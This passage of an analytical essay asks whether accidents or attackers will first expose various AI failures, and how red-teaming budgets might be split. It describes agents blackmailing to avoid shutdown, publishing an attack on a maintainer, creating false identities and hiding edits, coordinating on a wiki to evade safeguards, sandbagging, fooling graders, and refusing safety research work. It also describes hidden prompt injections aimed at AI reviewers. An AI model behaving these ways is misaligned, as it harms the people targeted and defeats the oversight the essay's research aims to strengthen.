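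Betley's team also trained a model on nearly the same code, but with users asking for it as teaching material. The effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that the model has before the bad training and that four unrelated kinds of bad examples share. Blocking the pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the bad training produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. These results suggest that narrow training brings out a character the model could already play.

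If a model misbehaved in a quarter of its answers, users would notice within hours, and the developer's staff would probably notice before release. An attacker could make the failure at most four times as common. But the rate depends heavily on which questions people ask. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions.

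Misaligned behaviour can even be absent from answers to the usual test questions and appear in answers to others. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, one of which came from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

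Diluting the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training examples. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour also made a model look safe on the standard questions, but prompts that resembled code still led to misaligned answers.

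Learning to cheat in training can have the same effect on a model as training on insecure code. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that models which had learned reward hacking in training also misbehaved more broadly. Further training on human preferences left one model well behaved in some contexts and misaligned in others. One remedy, which Anthropic has used on its own products, is to tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed. In smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that this removed the misalignment on standard questions. However, the misalignment could return when the model was later given the same instruction, or one that looked similar or had the opposite meaning.

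Real training data is more like these mixtures than like insecure code alone, so the version that depends on a cue seems more likely to reach the public. The cue could be ordinary. If one conversation in 10,000 mentions fishing, and the model gives a misaligned answer in 5% of those, it fails in one conversation in 200,000, which is about the rarest failure that OpenAI's replay method can measure. In a model with a billion daily uses, that would still happen 5,000 times a day. Some users would certainly complain if the answers praised Hitler.

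An attacker has little to gain from giving anglers offensive answers, so users will probably find this kind of failure first. Coding is the main exception, because a thief would be very interested in a cue that makes an agent write insecure code, and the agent's user might never notice the flaw.

### Coercion by agents

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of how agents behave when they face replacement. Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) describes the best-known test. Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email, from which it learned that the company would soon shut it down and replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In 96% of trials it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models and found that some "resorted to malicious insider behaviours" (quoted in Mawson,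 2026, *AI breaks through to the other side*). They included models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

The main criticism is that the scene was contrived, and Anthropic itself called such situations extremely unlikely. The 96% is the chance of blackmail once an agent has a motive, a secret and an email account. To estimate how often blackmail would happen in real offices, we would have to multiply that figure by the chance of all three occurring together, and nobody knows that chance. In May 2026 Anthropic suggested that the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival. If the model was completing a familiar story, it might behave better in a situation that doesn't resemble one.

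Two cases from 2026 suggest that coercion can happen without such a plot. In February Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the graph-drawing software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who understands each change. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) recounts that the agent researched him and published an angry attack on his character, which accused him of prejudice and included invented details. Shambaugh saw this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, though it wasn't blackmail, because the agent made no threat beforehand. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he read took the agent's side.

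The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The owner had supervised the agent very little, often sending messages such as "respond how you want". The agent's personality file included a description of it as a programming god and an instruction not to back down, but nothing like a jailbreak. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an AI.

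The second case began as a test but affected real people. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in July the institute gave agents a hacking challenge, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The most serious actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created several false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. (This may be the same episode that Willison quoted.)

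AISI hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone. A set-up mistake in some runs made the challenge seem impossible by legitimate means, which may have encouraged them. But in other runs agents took unauthorised action even though they had the instructions they needed. It isn't clear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Coercion that an AI agent starts on its own will probably come to light through an accident rather than an attack, and it may already have done so. Provoking it is much less useful to criminals than ordering an agent to help with extortion, because the agent's threats would serve its own task and not their plans. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Unordered threats are also hard to miss because they have to reach their victims, although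 a victim with a real secret may prefer to keep quiet.

### Teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the minimum for the 95% goal, would raise the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

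The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

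The programmers mostly kept to their own part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but explained the results of the news task less well. Neither a group chat nor having the agents review each other's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

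The researchers chose goals that conflict and tested only Claude models, so it is unknown how large the gap is in everyday work. But conflicts between cost and safety are not rare, and the failure can occur without an attacker. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another unprompted case, in which a swarm of agents that Google DeepMind had built to solve maths problems started cheating.

Accidents will probably come first here, although people may be slow to understand them. A program that misses sepsis cases also saves money, and each death may have another plausible explanation. To find the cause, the hospital would have to compare the program's decisions with the patients' outcomes.

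A hostile agent could do more directed harm. An attacker who took over the manager through prompt injection could instruct all eight programmers, and might give each only a harmless-looking part of the job. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversaries combined individually safe models to do things that neither could reliably do alone.

Agents can also influence each other without an attacker. During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. Still, directing a whole team of agents at a chosen victim usually takes intent. Attackers already know how to inject instructions into single agents, so they will probably be the first to do serious harm this way.

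### Graders and reviewers

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and some scientists use them to review papers. The grader has to read what the author wrote, so the author can try to influence the verdict.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that 18 papers on a public preprint site contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers in July 2025. Some asked for a positive review, while others gave a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper. The instructions consistently favoured the authors, so the study rejects the excuse that they were traps for reviewers who use AI improperly. There may have been many more cases, since an author could hide the text during review and remove it before publication.

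Banning AI reviews doesn't remove the opportunity for attackers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had rejected 497 papers connected with 398 reviewers who broke its rules on using language models.

Authors can also influence a review without any hidden text. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested the effect of rewording only a paper's abstract, leaving the science unchanged. The best method succeeded about 38% of the time. It raised ratings on a ten-point scale by 1.31 points with one AI reviewer and 0.88 with another. It took about five minutes, cost a dollar, and didn't require knowing which model would review the paper.

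*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) notes that some models resist manipulation much better than others when used as graders, but it also describes an experiment in which AI reviewers favourably assessed papers with no real experiments behind them. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes tests of 15 kinds of attack on 12 models. Graders were easier to fool when judging translations than when judging mathematics, where wording matters less. The template used to instruct the grader could change its resistance by up to 40 percentage points.

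By all four tests, attackers are more likely to find this misbehaviour first. An author gains a publication, has easy access, and can practise on another model until the score rises. The editor sees only a well-written abstract. Plenty of honest authors have probably raised an AI reviewer's score by polishing their prose, but neither they nor the editor would recognise this as a failure.

A model can learn to fool the grader used in its training without anyone intending it, so developers will probably find this failure in their own training runs before a saboteur causes it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found ordinary-looking strings that made graders accept wrong answers more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 test combinations. A model in training can produce such strings by chance and be rewarded for them. In experiments with maths problems, the grader ended up accepting wrong answers in five of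 ten training runs on one set of problems and three of ten on another. This didn't happen in any run after the researchers had trained the grader to resist those strings.

### Hidden goals

A model might also have a goal that it pursues only in rare conditions and doesn't disclose. An attacker who planted the goal as a backdoor knows the trigger from the start, but if the goal arose by accident in training, nobody knows the trigger at first.

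The public evidence is limited. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported deceptive behaviour in tests of advanced models. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classed this as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm. It also lists a news report that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. The fish recipes show that a model can behave very differently after a small cue, but a tendency to give bad answers about fishing is very different from a goal.

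If models can recognise tests, deliberate search becomes harder, though perhaps less so than one might expect. Suppose a model would steal whenever it had unsupervised control of a company's payments, which happens in one use in a million. If a tester stages this situation and the model recognises nine in ten stagings as fake, the remaining one in ten still reveals the theft. That is 100,000 times the rate in ordinary use, so the tester's main difficulty is thinking to test payments at all.

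An attacker has the same difficulty and less reason to try, since the model's goal is unlikely to be useful to him. With a billion uses a day, the model would have about 1,000 opportunities to steal, and a developer might eventually find one of the thefts in its records. A good audit could find the goal earlier. An accident seems slightly more likely than an attack to produce the first real case, but there is very little evidence either way.

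### Whether scale will expose everything anyway

One could object that accidents will reveal almost every failure before attackers do, because people now use AI so much. With a billion uses a day, a one-in-100-million failure would happen ten times a day, and long-running agents have more chances to fail. Agents have already deceived people, broken into other companies' systems and published an attack on a stranger, apparently without anyone telling them to. Only a deliberately planted trigger might seem rare enough to stay hidden.

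This is a good reason to expect rare failures to *happen* without attackers. But a failure can happen thousands of times before anybody learns of it, as happened with OpenAI's agents in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that they used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a private message board for about two months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, they made more than 15,000 edits in May and June. They exchanged ways to evade OpenAI's safeguards and gave backup pages names that would protect them if someone deleted pages in alphabetical order.

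Every edit was public, but nobody noticed until late August, when two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. Volunteers then searched for more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Much of this is unconfirmed. The researchers and volunteers were looking for signs of past failures, not trying to cause new ones.

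If none of 15,000 independent occurrences is reported, the chance of any one being reported is probably below one in 5,000. This is only a rough guide, because the wiki edits were all on one neglected site and so were far from independent. At one report per 5,000 occurrences, the failure that happens ten times a day would be reported about once every 500 days, and an attacker who knows what he wants doesn't have to wait for a report.

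Long tasks can also make failures harder to notice. After incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because checking whether each action is allowed doesn't show what the actions do together. AISI caught its agents within about three days of the first unauthorised action, but only because one agent's use of an anonymity network set off a general security alarm.

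Wide use therefore makes accidental discovery more likely when a failure is obvious to the person it affects, such as a public attack on them or a deleted database. It helps much less when the failure is a biased review or a subtly unsafe program. It also gives an attacker more people to target with the same attack.

### The predictions

The confidence figures are rough judgements. They refer to who will cause the first well-documented case, or who has already done so.

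| Failure | Likely first finder | Confidence | What would prove the prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment on ordinary questions | Developer's staff or ordinary users | 90% | Criminals exploit it in a released model before staff or users report it |
| Broad misalignment that needs an ordinary cue | Ordinary users | 70% | The first known case is an attacker using the cue, for example to get insecure code |
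| Coercion that nobody ordered | Accident, probably already | 85% | People turn out to have directed the known cases, and an attacker provokes the first real one |
| Agent teams that neglect safety | Accident, though someone may have to measure the harm | 80% | The first documented harm comes from an attacker who exploited the division of work |
| A hostile agent that steers a team | Attacker | 65% | An agent that no attacker controls is the first to lead a team into serious harm |
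| AI reviewers that authors can sway | Attackers, already | 95% | Records show that editors had identified accidental cases before authors began hiding instructions |
| Graders that a model learns to fool in training | Accident during training | 80% | The first confirmed case in a commercial model turns out to be sabotage |
| Hidden goals that appear in rare conditions | Accident, found in the developer's records | 55% | An attacker discovers the condition and uses it before a developer or user reports the goal |

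## What this means for red teaming

A developer can't search for every failure, and it will learn of some without searching. Suppose two failures each cost users $10,000 a day. Users complain about the first at once and the developer fixes it in two days, so it costs $20,000. The second leaves no sign, so it lasts a year and costs $3.65 million. Catching the second before release is worth about 180 times as much as catching the first.

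Replaying stored conversations takes little effort and finds common failures, including some that users miss but an automated grader can detect. It rarely shows what an email assistant does with a thief's message, because few stored conversations contain one, but a red team can write such a message. Red teaming is therefore most useful for finding failures that are rare in ordinary use, hard for users to notice, and valuable to an attacker.

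| Failure | Example | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Flattery, cheating on tasks | Replay with automated graders |
| Rare, with a gain for an attacker | An assistant that forwards private email to a stranger | Red teaming by people paid for each success |
| Rare and silent, with no obvious gain | A hidden goal | Audits by testers who can look inside the model |
| Rare but obvious | An agent that deletes a database | Backups, limits on what the agent may do, and users' reports |

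### Paying people to attack

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and AISI ran a public contest in which anyone could attack AI agents for a share of $171,800. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers succeeded repeatedly against every model. In one scenario, the goal was to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user identified to it as 14. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

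The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with small changes, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on one of Google's models.

Dziemian and colleagues found a more lopsided pattern in their later competition. They had 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. They also sampled attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, and none of these worked on Opus 4.5. Contestants could adapt an idea from one model to the next, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Still, defenders seem likely to learn more per hour from testing the most resistant model available than from testing an easy one.

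Red teams are often criticised for mostly copying known attacks, and the criticism is partly right. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the most versatile template accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all written by one contestant. The researchers also acknowledge that contestants may have arrived at similar templates because they all knew the same techniques. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore rely on only a few dozen ideas. Criminals copy too, so developers need to know whether old attacks still work, but they shouldn't mistake a large number of old attacks for a thorough search.

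The 2025 organisers encouraged variety by offering prizes for the first success against a target as well as for the total number of successes. New scenarios also encourage variety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a newer contest in which people attack agents in software that companies deploy. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the October relaunch of Gray Swan's platform came with $300,000 in prizes.

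Another limitation is that the organisers choose the targets, and more prize money won't change that. A contestant who must make an agent buy a gun may discover a new way to do it, but has no reason to report that the agent also pads its expense claims.

Results from competitions and private red teams are also easier to interpret when they include how much effort was made. A team that reports finding no jailbreak could have searched for an afternoon or a year. AISI's finding that its experts broke one model in ten minutes and another in more than seven hours is far more informative. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, adds that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

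The research organisation FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, but this shows only that these testers couldn't break them with their methods and budget. Once someone publishes a working attack, others can reuse it for almost nothing.

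### Looking for a planted goal

Competitions suit misbehaviours that everyone can define in advance, but testers looking for a model's hidden goal don't know what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could still find one. They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was.

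Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Access seems to have made the difference. The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). But this was one game with four teams, so the losing team may simply have been less skilled or less lucky.

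AISI's testers did much worse in a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide an ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the other three odd habits to confuse the testers. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly and wrongly labelled all three of the others as sandbagging. They then got permission to train the models further, and after another 80 person-hours they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

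The testers found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer was enough to restore its full ability, so a developer may be able to remove sandbagging that it can't reliably detect. But the same training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so the testers couldn't use improvement to identify the ones that were.

Outside testers rarely get the access that the winning teams had in Marks's game. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

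Companies have some good reasons for caution, including trade secrets and users' privacy. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They built automated auditors for three tasks and varied all three resources. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in measuring whether a small classifier treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in detecting a developer who had swapped the classifier's real answer for another one. For detecting lies by four open language models, seeing one layer of internal activity helped a great deal, but seeing further layers added little.

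The first two tasks used tiny classifiers, so these results don't show how much access an auditor of a leading model would need. They do suggest that a tester should negotiate for the kind of access the task requires. For example, unlimited queries would be a poor substitute for the training data if the aim is to find a hidden goal.

Outside testers are worth this trouble because they don't share the developer's blind spots or its interest in a clean result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but noticed that two Claude models often refused to do the work. When a model declines a task, testers have little chance to see whether it would have sabotaged the work.

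### Auditors that are themselves models

A team that has learned the answer can't play an auditing game again, and there aren't many skilled auditors. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers described AI agents that could take their place, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent could chat with the model, inspect its internal activity and search its training data. Working alone, it solved Marks's game in 13% of attempts, often because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. (They had used the same game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.)

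A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and brought out seven of the ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in other models. It also produced many suspicious conversations for a human to read.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much broader test. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or subtly promoting itself, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

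Tools for reading the models' internal activity helped less. This is compatible with the lesson of Marks's game, because searching the training data was one of the keys to winning that game, and none of the tools in this test allowed it. Investigators also made poor use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue plain text, they never did.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, averaging 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. These rates help to answer the criticism that finding no failure proves little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a hidden goal, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If tests on planted flaws show that the audit catches such goals half the time, the chance falls to 11%. If it catches only 22% of them, the chance falls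 only to 16%. Without planted flaws, the developer couldn't tell which figure applied.

It is hard to know how well planted flaws represent natural ones. Narrow training may leave traces that make a planted flaw easier to find, while a red team trying to win may hide a flaw better than an accident of training would. I expect detection rates from planted flaws to overestimate how often some natural flaws would be found and underestimate it for others, so they are best treated as a rough guide.

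The most widely used automated auditor is probably Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditing model holds long conversations with the model being tested, playing the user and simulating any tools, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May, when version 3.0 came out. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test for sabotage of AI research.

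An automated auditor's findings depend partly on what its designers worried about. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator the results of Petri's original scenarios, many of which offer the model a chance to commit serious sabotage. The investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It detected models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it got worse at detecting models that withheld information to protect animals, because it followed up Petri's suggestions and asked fewer questions of its own. It was in effect copying known attacks, and a wider range of scenarios should reduce this problem.

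Anthropic has also tested whether its real pre-release audit would catch a saboteur. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher who didn't know which models were which read the reports and some of the transcripts, and classified all five correctly within two hours.

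The automated report on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging the scores hid it. In an invented example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This result is encouraging, but Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and a model that did hide might leave no high-scoring transcripts.

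### Tests that a model can recognise

Someone without the authority to do so pressed one of those saboteurs to release another AI model to the public, and it refused. A tester who saw only the refusal would have recorded good behaviour. But in its written reasoning, the saboteur had considered that the request might be a trap, and that refusing would earn it trust it could use for sabotage later.

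Recognising a test can distort the results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because somebody is checking, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models controlling simulated robots, found the first pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. Suspicion may not be the reason for the difference, since the scenes that look most like tests may also be the ones where the danger is easiest to see.

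Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But a model might recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

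Testers can make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, does this by running the test in the same software, and with the same standing instructions, that the model would have in real use. Testers with access to the weights can also adjust the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues did this to a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test, and it then behaved during the test as it did with real users. Outside testers with only a chat window can't do this, which is one more reason to give some of them deeper access.

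### Dividing a budget

A red team can use a small trial to decide how to spend the rest of its money. Jones and colleagues tried this when choosing between two models that write attacks. The more capable model cost 10 to 100 times as much per attack as the other. They wanted to find the single attack most likely to work. They took a sample of attacks from each model, extended the straight line through its highest scores to forecast the result of spending the full budget on that model, and chose the model with the better forecast.

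The model that does better in a trial can still be the worse buy, as an invented example shows. Suppose one model costs ten times as much per attack as another. In a trial of 1,000 attacks each, the expensive model's best attack scores −1 and the cheap model's scores −1.2. Each tenfold increase in attacks raises the expensive model's best score by 1 and the cheap model's by 0.8. If the team can afford either 10,000 expensive attacks or 100,000 cheap ones, the forecast scores are 0 and 0.4, which correspond to success rates of about 37% and 51%. The cheap model remains the better buy until the budget would pay for ten million cheap attacks, at which point the two forecasts are equal.

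Jones and colleagues compared 223 combinations of budget, price and trial size. The forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Many of its mistakes mattered little because the two models were about equally good. The forecast's advantage is modest, and the experiment didn't include attackers who adapt when they fail.

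This method works only for misbehaviours that the team can already define and measure, so the team has to use judgement to divide the testing budget as a whole. For example, if a company has $1 million to test an email assistant before release, a reasonable split might be $100,000 for replay, $500,000 for attacks that would make money for a criminal, and $400,000 for failures that leave no visible sign.

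Replay gets the smallest share of the budget because its returns fall quickly. If replaying and grading a conversation costs ten cents, $100,000 pays for a million conversations, which gives a 95% chance of seeing any failure that happens at least three times in a million. Doubling the spending would only lower that threshold to 1.5 in a million. The same chance of seeing a one-in-100-million failure would cost $30 million.

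Attacks get the largest share of the budget because criminals will certainly search this product for them, and one successful attack might work against every customer. The 2025 competition attracted about ten attempts for each dollar in prizes, so $150,000 in prizes might attract 1.5 million attempts. The company should keep another $150,000 for a second contest after it has repaired what the first one finds. KataGo's defences worked well against old attacks but poorly against new ones, and the same could easily happen here. The remaining $200,000 would pay for computing, judging and repairs.

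The search for silent failures gets a large share of the budget because neither users nor criminals will report them. For example, the assistant might leave complaints about its maker out of its summaries. Most of this money should go to auditors who can examine the weights and the training data, and who read the worst transcripts themselves. About $100,000 should go to planting flaws in copies of the model, including some of a kind the auditors haven't seen. If they find only two of ten, the company should improve the audit before paying for more audits. Audits still miss so much that giving them more money than the attacks would be hard to justify.

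The budget split should depend on the product. A chatbot with no tools and no private data gives an attacker little to steal, so much of the budget for testing attacks could go to the search for silent failures. A coding agent that can publish software to millions of machines might need an even larger share for attacks than the email assistant.
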